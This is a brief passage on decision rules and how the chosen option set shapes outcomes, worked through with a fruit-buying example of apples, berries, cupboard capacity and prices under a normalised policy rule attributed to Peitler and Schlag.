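Somebody also has to decide which options are conceivable. To limit a planner's freedom to pick a convenient set, Peitler and Schlag recommend using only their two rules, the menu version for bargaining and the other for public policy. The fruit lovers could still argue over the set, because it affects what they buy. If their cupboard holds at most 100 apples and 50 berries, the policy rule maximises a/100 + b/50. With apples at $1 and berries at $2, every way of spending the whole budget scores the same, including the equal split. If they buy a cupboard with room for 200 apples, each apple counts for half as much, and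 the coalition spends all its money on berries.
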